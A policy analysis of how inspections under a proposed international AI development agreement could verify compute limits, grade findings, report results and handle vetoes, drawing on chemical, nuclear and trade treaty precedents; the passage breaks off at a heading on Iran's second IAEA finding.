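In their paper for the Safe AI Forum, Shih and colleagues describe three complementary ways to check a claim: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Whole-Lab Inspection is a strong form of oversight, since it relies on people looking at records and asking questions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes methods that fit the other two categories.

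One of these methods resembles a financial audit. The operator of a data centre keeps a register of everything its chips do. Inspectors rerun part of the declared work in a separate data centre that both sides trust and check whether the results match. Once they have confirmed enough of the register, the unconfirmed chip time is too short for a violation.

How much of a site's computing inspectors must confirm depends heavily on the rule. A site with 10,000 H100 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a month. At the speed assumed in the draft agreement, a prohibited run of 10²⁴ FLOP would need about 278,000 chip-hours, or 3.9% of the total, so inspectors would have to account for more than 96% of the site's time to rule one out. If the operator had disguised such a run as other work, rerunning 76 randomly chosen slices of the register would give inspectors a 95% chance of detecting it. A run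 of 10²² FLOP, the level at which reporting begins, would use less than 0.04% of the month's chip-hours, and inspectors would need to rerun about 7,800 slices to have the same chance. Both sample sizes assume that a rerun always exposes a false entry.

Other methods change the equipment to make the rule hard to break. Operators could connect chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections within each group and very slow connections to everything else. That would be enough for answering users' questions but not for a large training run. Scher and Thiergart also describe a tamper-resistant processor that sits beside each AI chip and records or restricts what it does.

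To rerun work, inspectors need a data centre that rival governments both trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". They judged in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of development, but that inspectors could begin physical visits immediately. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds legal protection for whistleblowers to these methods. An employee who saw a hidden run can describe it even if every technical check missed it.

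### Why one positive result is not a violation

Each of these checks can be wrong, and the consequences are easy to underestimate. Suppose that 5% of the sites inspectors visit have carried out an undeclared training run, and that a test flags 80% of those sites but also wrongly flags 5% of the sites that kept the rules. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has measured such rates for AI inspections.

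Out of 10,000 visits, 500 would be to sites that broke the rule, and the test would flag 400 of them. It would also flag 475 of the 9,500 compliant sites. A flagged site would therefore have a 400 in 875 chance, or about 46%, of having broken the rule:

P(violation | positive) = (0.80 × 0.05) ÷ (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 0.46

Innocent sites are so much more common than guilty ones that more than half of the positive results would be false alarms, even though the test clears 95% of innocent sites.

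Suppose inspectors apply a second test with the same error rates to the 875 flagged sites. It would flag 320 of the 400 violators and about 24 of the 475 innocent sites. Two positive results would raise the probability of a violation to about 93%. If the second test were negative, the probability would fall to about 15%, still three times what it was before anyone visited.

The 93% figure assumes that the two tests are independent, so an error in one does not make an error in the other more likely. Two analyses of readings from the same faulty power meter are not independent. If half of the innocent sites that tested positive on the first test also tested positive on the second, the figure after two positive results would be only about 57%.

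The IAEA's analysts compare three streams of information about a country: what the state declares, what the agency's inspectors collect, and material from other sources, including other governments (Krawec 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*). They reach conclusions roughly once a year. An AI inspectorate could similarly compare the developer's logs, the electricity company's meter readings and interviews with staff, since these are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason.

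False alarms matter even more for automatic monitoring. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual computing activity should trigger a challenge inspection without waiting for one state to accuse another. If a country has 200 declared data centres and the system checks each one monthly, a 5% false alarm rate would flag compliant sites about 120 times a year. The draft agreement allows 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. Staying within that limit would require a false alarm rate below 1%, or someone to screen the alarms first.

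Rival governments would also start from different suspicions. After the same positive result, a government that thought 20% of such sites were cheating would conclude that a violation was 80% likely, while one that thought 1% were cheating would put it at 14%. Both would be reasoning correctly. Inspectors can avoid this dispute by reporting how much the evidence should change anyone's mind. Here, they would report that a positive result is sixteen times as likely at a site that broke the rule as at one that kept it.

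### A scale for findings

Given the arithmetic, inspectors should probably grade the findings in a report so that readers do not mistake an odd meter reading for proof. Four grades would likely be enough.

| Grade | What supports it | In the power-use case |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | Inspectors recorded a fact and can show others the record | Power use over nineteen days fits training, and logs for six days are missing |
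| Unexplained | The operator has answered, and the answer does not fit the records | The operator blames a cooling fault, but the maintenance records show none |
| Probable | At least two independent kinds of evidence point to a prohibited run | Traffic between groups of chips also fits training |
| Confirmed | Direct evidence identifies the run, and both sides can check it | Inspectors recover the resulting model, with matching code and dates |

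A single positive result, which gives a probability of 46%, would justify no more than "unexplained". Two independent positive results would raise the probability to 93% and justify "probable". A third would raise the calculated probability to 99.5%, but that figure depends on knowing the error rates precisely, which inspectors will not for some years. It is safer to keep "confirmed" for direct evidence.

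The operator's answer comes early in the scale because many anomalies have ordinary explanations, and an operator that can produce a repair invoice should not have to wait for a council meeting to do so. Even a confirmed finding does not settle the question of compliance. For example, the draft agreement lets its technical body exempt certain medical and self-driving systems.

### Why AI tests are harder to grade than chemical samples

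Chemical inspectors have an advantage in reaching the higher grades because they can divide a sample. Under the general inspection rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspected state's representatives normally take the sample while inspectors watch, and the state may keep a portion or a duplicate. If a sample leaves the site, at least two designated laboratories must analyse it. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) notes that these laboratories take proficiency tests to keep their status. If the result is disputed, both sides can test the same material again.

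With an AI model, inspectors first need to know that they tested the right one. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by Amodo, a group that builds verification tools, lists among the claims inspectors might check that the model running on certain chips is the one that passed certain evaluations. A sealed copy of the model's weights, with a digital fingerprint that both sides hold, could serve as the duplicate sample. Scher and Thiergart describe secure hardware that would run only test code approved by both countries, without revealing either side's secrets to the other. In 2024, they doubted that existing chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

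Inspectors who have the right model must still work out what its test result means. A laboratory looks for a known compound, using instruments with known limits. A model's score depends on how the testers phrase their questions, what tools they provide and how long they persist. Two teams using the same method might get the same low score and both miss a dangerous ability, so their agreement would not be independent evidence in the way that two laboratory results are.

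A deeper difference, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, is that chemical inspectors check whether a substance is present, while AI inspectors may have to judge whether an ability is dangerous. A nerve agent such as sarin has no civilian use, but the same chips and skills can be used for medicine or cyberattacks. The researchers also expect AI inspection procedures to need continual revision because AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, whereas the chemical procedures of 1997 still largely hold.

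Inspectors should therefore treat success and failure on a test differently. If a model completes a prohibited task in front of both sides' inspectors and does so again on request, the inspectors can record the finding as "confirmed". If it fails, they can record only that these testers, using these methods, did not obtain the behaviour.

### From the site to the final report

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the clearest published rules on what happens after an inspection. When an ordinary inspection ends, the team meets the inspected state's representatives and gives them its preliminary findings in writing, with a list of everything it will take away. The team leader signs the document, and a representative of the state countersigns to show that the state has read it, without necessarily agreeing with it. The meeting must end within 24 hours of the end of the inspection.

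The inspectors then have ten days to write a factual final report. They must describe how well the state cooperated and include any question they could not resolve on site. The report goes immediately to the inspected state, whose written comments become an annex. The report and comments must reach the Director-General within 30 days of the inspection. If doubts remain, the Director-General asks the state for clarification. If the state's response does not resolve them, or if the facts suggest a breach, the Director-General informs the organisation's Executive Council without delay.

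OPCW's *Revised Templates for Preliminary Findings and Final Inspection Reports* (2016) sets the standard forms that inspectors use to report on routine inspections of chemical sites. The forms show a secrecy grade and have a space for the team leader's initials. Standard forms make it easier to compare reports from different countries and harder to leave out an awkward heading.

Part X of the annex sets a separate timetable for challenge inspections, which overrides the general rules where the two differ. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country, and has up to 108 hours after they arrive to let them inside the site. Much of this time is for negotiating the exact boundary of the inspection. The inspection may last up to 84 hours unless the inspectors and the state agree to extend it, according to US Bureau of Industry and Security rules. The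 team must submit a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning, and the inspected state sees a draft of the final report within 20 days.

| Step in a challenge inspection | Chemical Weapons Convention | Draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the site | Up to 108 hours after inspectors reach the country | Within 24 hours of the Executive Council's call |
| Length of the visit | 84 hours, unless both sides agree to extend it | No limit |
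| Preliminary report | Within 72 hours of the team's return | No deadline |
| Draft to the inspected party | Within 20 days of the inspection | No provision |
| Final report | Within 30 days of the inspection | No deadline |

The draft agreement gets inspectors in much faster than the convention does, for good reason. Chemical stocks and production equipment are bulky, so the convention has the inspected state record vehicles leaving the site until the inspectors can take over. It exempts departing people and their private cars from inspection. That exemption would be a serious gap for AI, because an employee could carry a model's weights out on a drive in a pocket. The draft agreement allows officials to search people as well as vehicles. Neither arrangement would stop someone from deleting logs or sending files over a network, so an AI treaty would also need to require the operator to preserve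 its records from the moment of notice, preferably with copies that it cannot alter.

Some of the convention's other protections would not suit AI either. An inspected state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off its computers, provided it makes every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is hiding nothing relevant. Computers are usually secondary at a chemical plant, but at an AI developer they contain most of what the inspectors came to see. Random selection, which the convention also permits, would be a more useful protection. The inspectors choose a certain number of rooms, or for AI, files, and the state opens those.

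The draft agreement has much less detail on what happens after the visit. It sets no deadline for the inspectors' report and gives the inspected party no chance to comment before the report is final. Under its separate procedure for raising concerns, a state must acknowledge another state's concern within 36 hours and answer it within five days. A similar period for comments on an inspection report would fit the agreement's general emphasis on speed.

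The IAEA works differently because it monitors countries continuously. Under its statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. The statute sets no deadline for these steps. That suits a system that assesses a country over a year or more, but an AI developer could finish several training runs in that time.

### Who gets to read it

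Confidentiality protects secrets unrelated to the violation and encourages people to be frank. Treaty drafters can easily confuse these two purposes.

The nuclear power industry relies heavily on the second. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), a body of companies that run nuclear plants, organises peer reviews of each plant. According to WANO's *Peer Review*, each review produces a report on strengths and areas for improvement. After the Fukushima accident, WANO moved towards reviewing each plant every four years, with a follow-up halfway through. It also gives each plant a confidential numerical rating, as Nuclear Plant Journal (2018) reported. WANO's *2014 Year-End Highlights Report* says the secrecy is necessary for evaluating members' performance.

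Secrecy can keep useful findings even from companies within the industry. WANO's *Industry Guideline Pre Operational Safety Reviews* (2025) notes that companies building their first plant may not yet be members, so they cannot read the results of earlier reviews. The IAEA also sends safety teams to nuclear plants, and at least some of their reports become available. IAEA's *Report of the Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) Mission to EPZ*, which is available in full on a Dutch government site, sets out recommendations for the Borssele plant in the Netherlands after a visit in September 2014 and a follow-up in December 2016. IAEA's *OSART Mission Highlights 2016–2018* spreads the lessons more widely by collecting common problems and good practices from many visits.

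Confidential peer review could work well for faults that are not treaty violations. For example, inspectors looking for a hidden training run may notice that the developer stores its logs carelessly. If they raise this privately with the developer, staff have less reason to hide such problems on the next visit. Peer review would be a poor model for deciding whether a country has broken a treaty, because every government that relies on the treaty needs to be told the result.

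The draft agreement is inconsistent about confidentiality. Under Article X, challenge inspectors must take "absolute care" of sensitive information and pass on to the Executive Council only what is relevant to the agreement. Under Article IX, reports on banned research should also keep as much as possible confidential. But another part of Article X requires the Coalition Technical Body to give the United States and China everything it receives or produces that bears on compliance, without filtering or withholding anything. Whatever an inspector writes down as relevant will therefore reach both governments in full. In practice, the inspector on site would be the main safeguard for a developer's secrets, and would have to decide quickly what to leave out of the notes.

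The same difficulty affects tests of models. Under Article XIII, the technical body "may provide a summary" of the results to governments, which implies that it can withhold the details. But the rule in Article X appears to entitle the two largest members to those details. Scher and colleagues would need to say which article prevails.

Smaller members would have no general right to see an inspection report, although the Council may invite selected countries into its discussions and share sensitive material with them. The public would normally see nothing. Article XIII allows the Director-General to release detailed information if that may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction, but routine findings are very unlikely to meet that condition. A regular public summary of how many sites the inspectors visited and how many findings they made at each grade would reveal no trade secrets,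 and it would let smaller countries see whether the inspectors were finding anything.

### Whether to record disagreement

Inspectors from rival countries will sometimes interpret the same evidence differently. They can negotiate until everyone accepts the wording, or publish the disagreement in the report.

A single agreed text is attractive because a divided report gives a government an excuse to do nothing. An inspector who works for a state may also dissent because that state told them to. If officials from the inspected country objected to every finding, readers would soon ignore their objections, and the reports would look weaker than the evidence justified.

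Negotiation can also hide disagreement between inspectors. Suppose the American inspectors grade the missing logs as "probable" evidence of a hidden run and the Chinese inspectors grade them as "observed". If they compromised on "unexplained", the report would give a grade that neither group believed, and the Council would not know that they had disagreed. Agreement is strong evidence when inspectors are free to dissent, particularly if one of them works for the country under inspection, but readers can learn very little from it when the rules require it.

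The Chemical Weapons Convention has a sensible way of recording disagreement. Its general rules allow inspectors to attach differing observations to the final report, and the inspected state's comments go in a separate annex. This lets readers tell an inspector's technical doubt from a government's defence of itself. In a challenge inspection, the state may ask for changes to the draft, but the organisation's staff decide whether to accept them.

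An AI inspectorate should probably record dissent in the same way, and it could require a dissenting inspector to sign the objection, identify the disputed observation or grade, and name a test that would settle it. Two inspectors who disagree about what a power meter showed can read it again, but if they disagree about what the reading implies, they should send both grades to the Council, with the reasons for each. An inspector acting on instructions could still object to everything, but would have to propose a new test each time, and the results would gradually show whether the objections had any basis.

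## Whether members can block inspections, findings and recommendations

Inspectors can write a report only if a political body lets them visit the site, and the report changes little unless that body then acts on it. A government that wants to shield a developer can oppose the inspection, object to members of the team, resist the finding, or vote against the remedy.

At each point, much depends on what happens by default when members disagree. Suppose a council of 51 states is considering whether to inspect the data centre with the unexplained power use. The accusing and accused states cannot vote. Of the others, 25 support an inspection and 24 oppose it. If opening an inspection takes 30 votes, it does not happen. If stopping one takes three-quarters of the council, it goes ahead. The same votes lead to different results because the first rule requires supporters to find more allies, while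 the second requires opponents to do so.

### Opening an inspection

Two arms control treaties use these opposite defaults. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* lets any member demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless, within 12 hours, three-quarters of all members of the organisation's Executive Council judge the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. Neither the accusing nor the accused state takes part in the vote. The council has 41 members, so stopping an inspection needs 31 votes. If both states in the dispute hold seats, the inspection goes ahead if at least nine of the other 39 members support it or abstain.

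The Director-General prepares the inspection while the council deliberates. The deliberations may not delay the inspection, so a member cannot stall it by prolonging the debate.

Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not yet in force, preparations for an inspection stop, by contrast, unless at least 30 of the 51 members of the Executive Council approve it within 96 hours (CTBTO, 2023). The accusing and accused states may join the discussion but not vote. If both hold seats, 20 of the other members can prevent the inspection by voting no or abstaining.

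A large minority of members can prevent an inspection from being approved, but once approved it continues by default. The inspectors must send a progress report within 25 days of approval, and their work continues unless 26 members, a majority, vote within 72 hours to end it. Drilling needs 26 votes in favour, as does an extension beyond the first 60 days. If the inspectors recommend stopping, the inspection ends unless 34 members vote to continue.

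The test ban treaty's inspection rules have never been used, because the treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states have all ratified it. Any one of them can keep the inspection system from starting by not ratifying.

Both treaties use penalties as well as votes to discourage false accusations. According to CTBTO, the test ban treaty's council can require a state to pay for the preparations if its request was frivolous or abusive. It can also suspend the state's right to request inspections or to sit on the council. Under the chemical convention, the council considers whether a state that makes an abusive accusation should pay some of the cost of the inspection.

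### Choosing the team

A government that loses the vote on an inspection may still try to influence who carries it out. Under both treaties, the Director-General chooses the team. Under the chemical convention, the organisation circulates its list of inspectors in advance, and a state may reject names on it. Once the state has received notice of an inspection, it can no longer ask for anyone on the team to be removed. A government can therefore exclude someone it believes to be a spy, but it cannot use objections to inspectors to delay a particular visit.

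The accusing state can also ask to send an observer. The accused state may refuse, but under the Chemical Weapons Convention the refusal goes into the final report.

### Adopting a finding

Under both treaties, the Director-General sends the inspectors' final report to every member before the council considers whether a violation occurred. A government can dispute the finding or try to prevent a compliance determination, but it cannot use a council vote to keep the report from the other members.

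The rules for the determination differ between treaties. The test ban treaty requires two-thirds of all council members, or 34 votes, and the accused state still has no vote. The Chemical Weapons Convention also usually requires two-thirds of the whole council, or 28 votes. However, it gives the accusing and accused states a right to take part in the review, and does not repeat the rule that excluded them from the council's decision on whether to inspect.

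The International Atomic Energy Agency's Board of Governors can act with far fewer votes. Under the IAEA's statute, most decisions need only a majority of the members present and voting, while the budget needs two-thirds. If all 35 members attended and 15 abstained, 11 votes would carry a resolution. The article on voting does not bar a Board member from voting on its own case, but that member has only one vote.

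Other fields have gone further to stop a losing party from blocking a report. At the World Trade Organization (WTO), a panel's report on a trade dispute takes effect unless a party appeals or every member at the meeting agrees to reject it, a rule known as reverse consensus. Adoption is practically automatic because the country that won the case can refuse to reject the report. Before 1995, the WTO's predecessor needed ordinary consensus to adopt a report, so the losing country could block it. The WTO still appoints its appeal judges by ordinary consensus, and the United States later used this rule to disable appeals by blocking appointments.

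The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that reviews countries' defences against money laundering, works by consensus, but the assessed country cannot block its own report alone. A strict consensus-minus-one rule would require every other member to agree, so a single ally could still block the report on that country's behalf.

### Agreeing on a remedy

Governments are usually most cautious about the last vote. Under the test ban treaty, the conference of all members decides on serious measures, such as suspending a state's rights. The CTBTO's published rules require the conference to seek consensus first. If that fails, its president postpones the vote for 24 hours and tries to broker an agreement. If members still disagree, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide.

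Treaty bodies can also refer a case to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto sanctions, including sanctions against themselves. The United States or China could therefore block sanctions even if a finding against it had passed every vote in the treaty body. By then, however, the other governments would have read the inspectors' report.

### What happens by default in the draft agreement

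Scher and colleagues based their Executive Council on the nuclear agency's Board, which is a strange model for the voting rule because the Board decides by majority. Article III of the draft agreement requires consensus for every proactive decision of the Council. Each member, including the two founding members, can therefore block such a decision, much as a permanent member can on the UN Security Council.

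Article X applies the same rule to challenge inspections. Any party to the agreement can request one, but the United States and China must both approve it, even if the site is in one of those two countries. If they approve it, the accused state can still interfere through its say over the inspectors. The technical body is supposed to maintain lists of approved inspectors, which might prevent some disputes, but the text has no rule for cases where the accusing and accused states cannot agree on a team.

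The technical body's decisions stand unless a Council member vetoes them. A government can stop an inspection just by withholding its agreement, but to stop a technical decision it has to object openly. The draft sets no deadline for objecting, so a decision could remain uncertain for months. The Director-General's appointment and the budget also require consensus, so a government that did not want to veto a particular decision could instead leave the technical body without a leader or money.

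The default is reversed for training runs that developers declare. Article IV requires both American and Chinese inspectors to approve a medium-sized run, so a deadlock stops the training. This suits an agreement that treats dangerous training as a much worse mistake than delay, but the rule also invites bargaining over unrelated matters. Chinese inspectors could hold up an American model until American inspectors approved a Chinese one, even if neither side had found anything wrong with the code.

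Together, these rules treat honest developers more harshly than secretive ones. A developer that declares a run needs permission from two rival governments, but if it hides the run, its own government can block the inspection that might expose it. The safeguards on a declared run also weaken once training begins. The technical body can order a pause if it sees worrying abilities, but under Article III either government can veto that order.

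Scher and colleagues argue that consensus makes the agreement resistant to short-term pressure, because neither power can relax the limits alone. This is a good reason to require consensus for changing the rules, but not to require a suspected violator's consent to an investigation under rules it has already accepted.

| Decision | Rule | If members disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical convention: challenge inspection | Three-quarters of the council must vote to stop it | The inspection goes ahead |
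| Test ban treaty: opening an inspection | 30 of 51 council members must approve | No inspection |
| Test ban treaty: continuing after the first report | 26 of 51 must vote to end it | The inspection continues |
| Nuclear agency's Board: most decisions | Majority of those present and voting | The majority prevails; a tie defeats the proposal |
| WTO: dispute report | Every member must reject it | The report takes effect |
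| FATF: country report | Consensus, but the assessed country cannot block alone | A lone objection from that country fails |
| Draft agreement: challenge inspection | The United States and China must both approve | No inspection |
| Draft agreement: technical decision | Either power can veto it | The decision falls |
| Draft agreement: medium-sized training run | Both powers' inspectors must approve | No training |
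| Draft agreement: emergency change to limits | The Director-General acts alone; both powers must approve an extension | The change lapses after 30 days |

### How much the voting rule matters

A small example shows how each rule affects true and false findings. In a hypothetical council of five members, the inspected party always votes against a finding. Each of the other four votes independently, backing a true finding with probability 0.8 and a false one with probability 0.3. These invented probabilities describe members who judge evidence fairly well but sometimes make mistakes.

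Under unanimity, the inspected party's vote defeats every finding. Under consensus minus one, all four of the others must agree, which happens with probability 0.8⁴, or 41%, for a true finding and 0.3⁴, or 0.8%, for a false one. A majority of three needs at least three of the four:

P(true finding passes) = 4 × 0.8³ × 0.2 + 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.82

The same calculation for a false finding gives 8%. Under reverse consensus, one supporter is enough to adopt a finding, so a true finding fails only if all four reject it.

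| Rule | Votes needed from the other four | True findings that pass | False findings that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Cannot pass | 0% | 0% |
| Consensus minus one | 4 | 41% | 0.8% |
| Majority of three | 3 | 82% | 8% |
| Reverse consensus | 1 | 99.8% | 76% |

Consensus minus one blocks more than half of the true findings but almost never condemns an innocent state. Reverse consensus lets nearly all true findings through, but it also often condemns innocent states. If half of the findings that reach the council are true, a finding that passes under consensus minus one will be true about 98% of the time, compared with 91% under a majority and 57% under reverse consensus. A vote under reverse consensus would therefore add very little to what the inspectors had already reported.

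The best rule therefore depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If a council wrongly opens an inspection, the accused state has an unwelcome visit and loses some secrecy. Wrongly imposing sanctions does much more damage, so it makes sense for inspections to be easy to start and for sanctions to need broad agreement. Members would also vote on sanctions after reading the inspectors' report, when they should be better at telling true accusations from false ones.

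Reverse consensus works at the WTO partly because a panel has already examined the legal arguments. An AI inspectorate that copied the rule would need an equally careful process before its reports reached the council, because the council would no longer catch many mistakes.

### Allies and rivals on a council

Real governments do not judge evidence independently, because they trade favours, follow their allies and fear retaliation. In November 2024, for example, Iran's foreign minister phoned his counterparts in six countries on the nuclear agency's Board to warn them against adopting a resolution on Iran, according to Iran International, a London-based broadcaster.

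If one of the four other members in the example always votes with the inspected party, nothing can pass under consensus minus one. Under majority voting, a finding then needs the votes of all three remaining members, so the share of true findings that pass falls from 82% to 51%. If two members always vote with the inspected party, the three of them form a majority and can block everything under every rule except reverse consensus.

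Alliances can also lead to findings against innocent states. If the accusing state and one ally always vote yes, they need only one of the other two members for a majority. In that case, 96% of true findings pass, but so do 51% of false ones.

In the extreme case, all four members follow a single leader. Consensus minus one, majority voting and reverse consensus then give the same results, passing 80% of true findings and 30% of false ones. Requiring more votes protects an innocent state only when the extra votes come from governments that decide independently. Treaty drafters should therefore care about who sits on the council as much as about how many votes a decision requires.

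### A council with only two members

In a council made up only of the United States and China, the accused state could always block a decision under either unanimity or majority voting, because a majority of two is two. If the accused state lost its vote, the accusing state would decide alone.

Reverse consensus would also let the accuser decide the outcome if governments brought their own accusations. It could work better if only the technical body could propose a finding. A government that suspected its rival would then have to persuade the technical staff first, and their finding would stand unless both governments rejected it. This would make the Director-General very powerful, which both governments might refuse to accept.

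Adding members would allow majority decisions only if the voting rule also changed. Suppose three more states joined the Council and it decided by majority. If the accuser always voted yes and the accused always voted no, the three newcomers would settle every dispute between the two powers. With the same probabilities as before, at least two of the newcomers would back a true finding 90% of the time and a false one 22% of the time.

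The draft agreement allows the Council to grow but keeps the consensus rule, so each new member would add a veto. This would make inspections harder to open, even in countries outside the Council. If each member independently had a 0.8 probability of backing a justified request, a Council of two would approve it 64% of the time and a Council of five 33%.

### Why governments want a veto

A great power may refuse to join an agreement without a veto. In 1945, the United States and the Soviet Union both insisted on one in the UN Security Council. The two countries that would most need inspection under an AI agreement could also do the most to defeat it by staying out. Scher and colleagues leave the eventual membership of their proposed Council to negotiation because, they note, powerful states will join only if the agreement serves their national security and economic interests.

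Letting members veto inspections weakens an agreement, but it can be worthwhile if it makes governments more likely to sign. If a veto halved the number of violations inspectors caught but made the agreement three times as likely to exist, the expected number caught would be 50% higher with the veto. The comparison is harder if governments cheat more because they know they can block inspections.

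The veto also protects an innocent state from a hostile majority. A false accusation could give rivals a pretext to enter its leading AI companies, read their code and question their staff. Any secrets they learned would stay exposed even if the council later rejected the finding. This is the best argument for letting a state object before an inspection begins, rather than only when the council votes on a remedy.

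Finally, no voting rule can force a nuclear-armed state to admit inspectors. If the United States or China were determined to refuse, outvoting it would lead to a confrontation but perhaps not to an inspection. A veto lets both sides back down while staying in the agreement, which may be better than one of them leaving.

### What a veto costs

The last argument overlooks the difference between refusing an inspection and having a right to refuse it. A state without a veto openly breaks the agreement if it keeps inspectors out after the council has approved a visit. A veto would let it block the visit within the rules, and other governments would then have to argue about the original suspicion, for which they may have little evidence because the inspection never happened.

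A veto would also let the two countries with the largest AI industries exempt themselves, leaving most of the dangerous work beyond challenge. Smaller countries would notice that the Council could inspect them but not its founding members, and some might refuse to join.

The power to block would also harm innocent states. If American intelligence suspected a secret Chinese training run and China blocked an inspection, the suspicion would remain. Even if China admitted inspectors and they found nothing, the United States could block the Council from clearing it, and the draft agreement doesn't close cases automatically after a set time. The agreement also lets states act alone against dangerous AI work in some circumstances, so if the joint procedure were blocked, an accused state might face a rival that had given up on a joint answer and could act alone.

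The harm a veto does depends on where it applies. If it covers only the most serious remedies, it still protects a great power from sanctions, while other governments can learn what happened and decide how to respond. They lose that ability if a member can veto the opening of an inspection. If the United States and China insist on keeping a veto, it would do the least harm at the remedy stage. Inspections that members can't veto could expose secrets, but limits on their number and scope can reduce that risk.

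### Limiting the veto without abolishing it

The simplest way to limit blocking is to take away the accused state's vote in its own case. The chemical weapons and nuclear test ban treaties both do this when their councils decide whether to inspect. This works in a council with many members, but in a council of two it lets the accuser decide alone.

Older treaties between Washington and Moscow avoided that problem by not putting individual inspections to a vote. The 1987 missile treaty allowed each side twenty short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, fifteen a year for the next five, and ten a year for the last five. Within that quota, each side could choose which of the agreed sites to inspect, and the other had to admit its inspectors. Both accepted in advance that some inspections would prove unnecessary.

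The draft agreement caps challenge inspections at twenty a year. Drafters could turn that cap into an entitlement by letting the United States and China each use, say, ten without the other's approval. A government that used its quota to harass the other would have fewer inspections left when it had a real suspicion. The main difficulty is that the 1987 quota applied to listed missile sites, whereas inspectors looking for a secret training run would also need access to undeclared sites.

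#### Automatic triggers

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose automatic triggers that would open an inspection once monitoring data crossed an agreed threshold. The data would come from electricity grids, semiconductor exports and cloud computing, and from measurements that operators supply voluntarily.

Governments would still argue about where to set the threshold that triggers an inspection, but agreement should be easier before they know which site will cross it first than after one has been accused. The trigger would fail if members could then veto each inspection, so the veto would have to apply only to changes in the threshold.

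A good trigger should probably require two independent signals. For 200 data centres checked monthly, adding a second test with the same 5% false alarm rate would cut false alarms from about 120 a year to about six, well within the draft's limit. It would also miss more violations. If each test alone detected 80% of them, requiring both would lower detection to 64% in any one month.

Much of the data would come from the country under suspicion, which could withhold or alter it. The rule should therefore also treat a long gap in the data as a warning sign. Operators who knew the threshold might keep their power use just below it, so inspectors would need to make some random visits.

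#### Temporary measures

Article III of the draft agreement lets the Director-General immediately change the limits on training computation, the size of chip clusters that need monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research if waiting for the Council to agree would create a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Scher and colleagues do not specify whether a member can veto the change during those thirty days, or whether the Director-General can renew it.

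The same approach could work for investigations. At the speeds the draft assumes, a data centre with 10,000 H100 chips could complete a prohibited run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours. If a council took the 96 hours the test ban treaty allows for a vote, the site could finish three such runs before members decided. An order to preserve evidence has to come before the vote to be useful.

The Director-General could have the power to order an operator to keep its logs, model files and power records for thirty days while the Council considered an inspection. This would place little burden on the operator and reveal no secrets. A temporary halt to training would be more serious because it would leave expensive chips idle. Governments would probably accept a halt without a vote only if it lasted no more than a few days, and they might want compensation if the suspicion proved false.

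#### Publishing disagreement

A member that cannot win a vote may still be able to tell others why it disagrees. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Director-General sends every member the accusing and accused states' assessments and any views that other members submit. Under the test ban treaty, the Director-General must tell every member within 24 hours whether the council has approved or refused an inspection.

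The draft agreement has no similar right. A useful addition would be a short notice to all parties whenever the Council fails to approve an inspection. The notice would name the states that blocked the request and give their reasons, but leave out intelligence sources and commercial secrets.

A refusal is stronger evidence of a violation when innocent governments rarely refuse inspections. Suppose that 5% of challenged sites have broken the rules and that a guilty government always blocks an inspection. If innocent governments also block half of all requests to protect their secrets, a refusal raises the probability of a violation only to about 10%. If they block one request in ten, a refusal raises it to about 34%. If inspections protected secrets better, fewer innocent governments would have a reason to refuse, so a refusal would raise more suspicion.

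## What happened when governments tried to block findings

A government that cannot win a vote in a treaty body can still keep inspectors out, delay the decision or stop anyone from acting on it. Governments did all three in the disputes over Iran's nuclear programme and Syria's chemical weapons. They have also blocked findings less visibly, by never requesting a challenge inspection and by leaving the WTO without appeal judges.

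### Iran and the nuclear agency's Board

Iran's safeguards agreement with the IAEA lets inspectors account for the country's nuclear material. The agency's Board of Governors found Iran in breach of the agreement in 2005 and again in 2025. Each finding needed only a majority of the members voting, and no member could veto it.

Iran first tried to stop inspectors from collecting evidence. In February 2003, it refused them access to a workshop in Tehran that had made parts for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. In March, it would not let them take samples there. By the time they did in August, Iran had removed equipment and renovated part of the workshop. In October, it admitted testing centrifuges there with uranium gas. *Letter dated 6 February 2006 from the Secretary-General* (Annan, 2006) forwarded the agency's file on these events to the UN Security Council.

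The Board, which usually decides by consensus, found Iran in non-compliance on 24 September 2005 by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions. Reluctant members could not block the finding, but they weakened the measures that accompanied it. To win votes, Western members dropped their demand for an immediate referral to the Security Council and then a November deadline for the agency's next report, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Cites Iran on Safeguards Failures*.

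The IAEA Board referred Iran to the Security Council on 4 February 2006, by 27 votes to 3 with 5 abstentions. The roll calls in Iran Watch's *IAEA* (2005) and *IAEA* (2006) show that Brazil, China, Russia, Sri Lanka and Yemen voted in favour after abstaining in September 2005. Russia and China did so under a compromise that the Council would not decide whether to act until after the Board's March meeting. The Council later ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear work, and imposed sanctions when Iran did not comply.

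The referral also reduced the inspectors' access. According to Kerr's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, Iran responded the next day by ending its voluntary compliance with the Additional Protocol, which allows more intrusive visits, including to undeclared sites. The agency had to remove cameras and seals that the basic agreement did not require. A week after the vote, Iran began feeding uranium gas into a centrifuge. But it had already broken the seals on its enrichment equipment in January, so the referral probably sped up a decision Iran had largely made.

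#### The second finding

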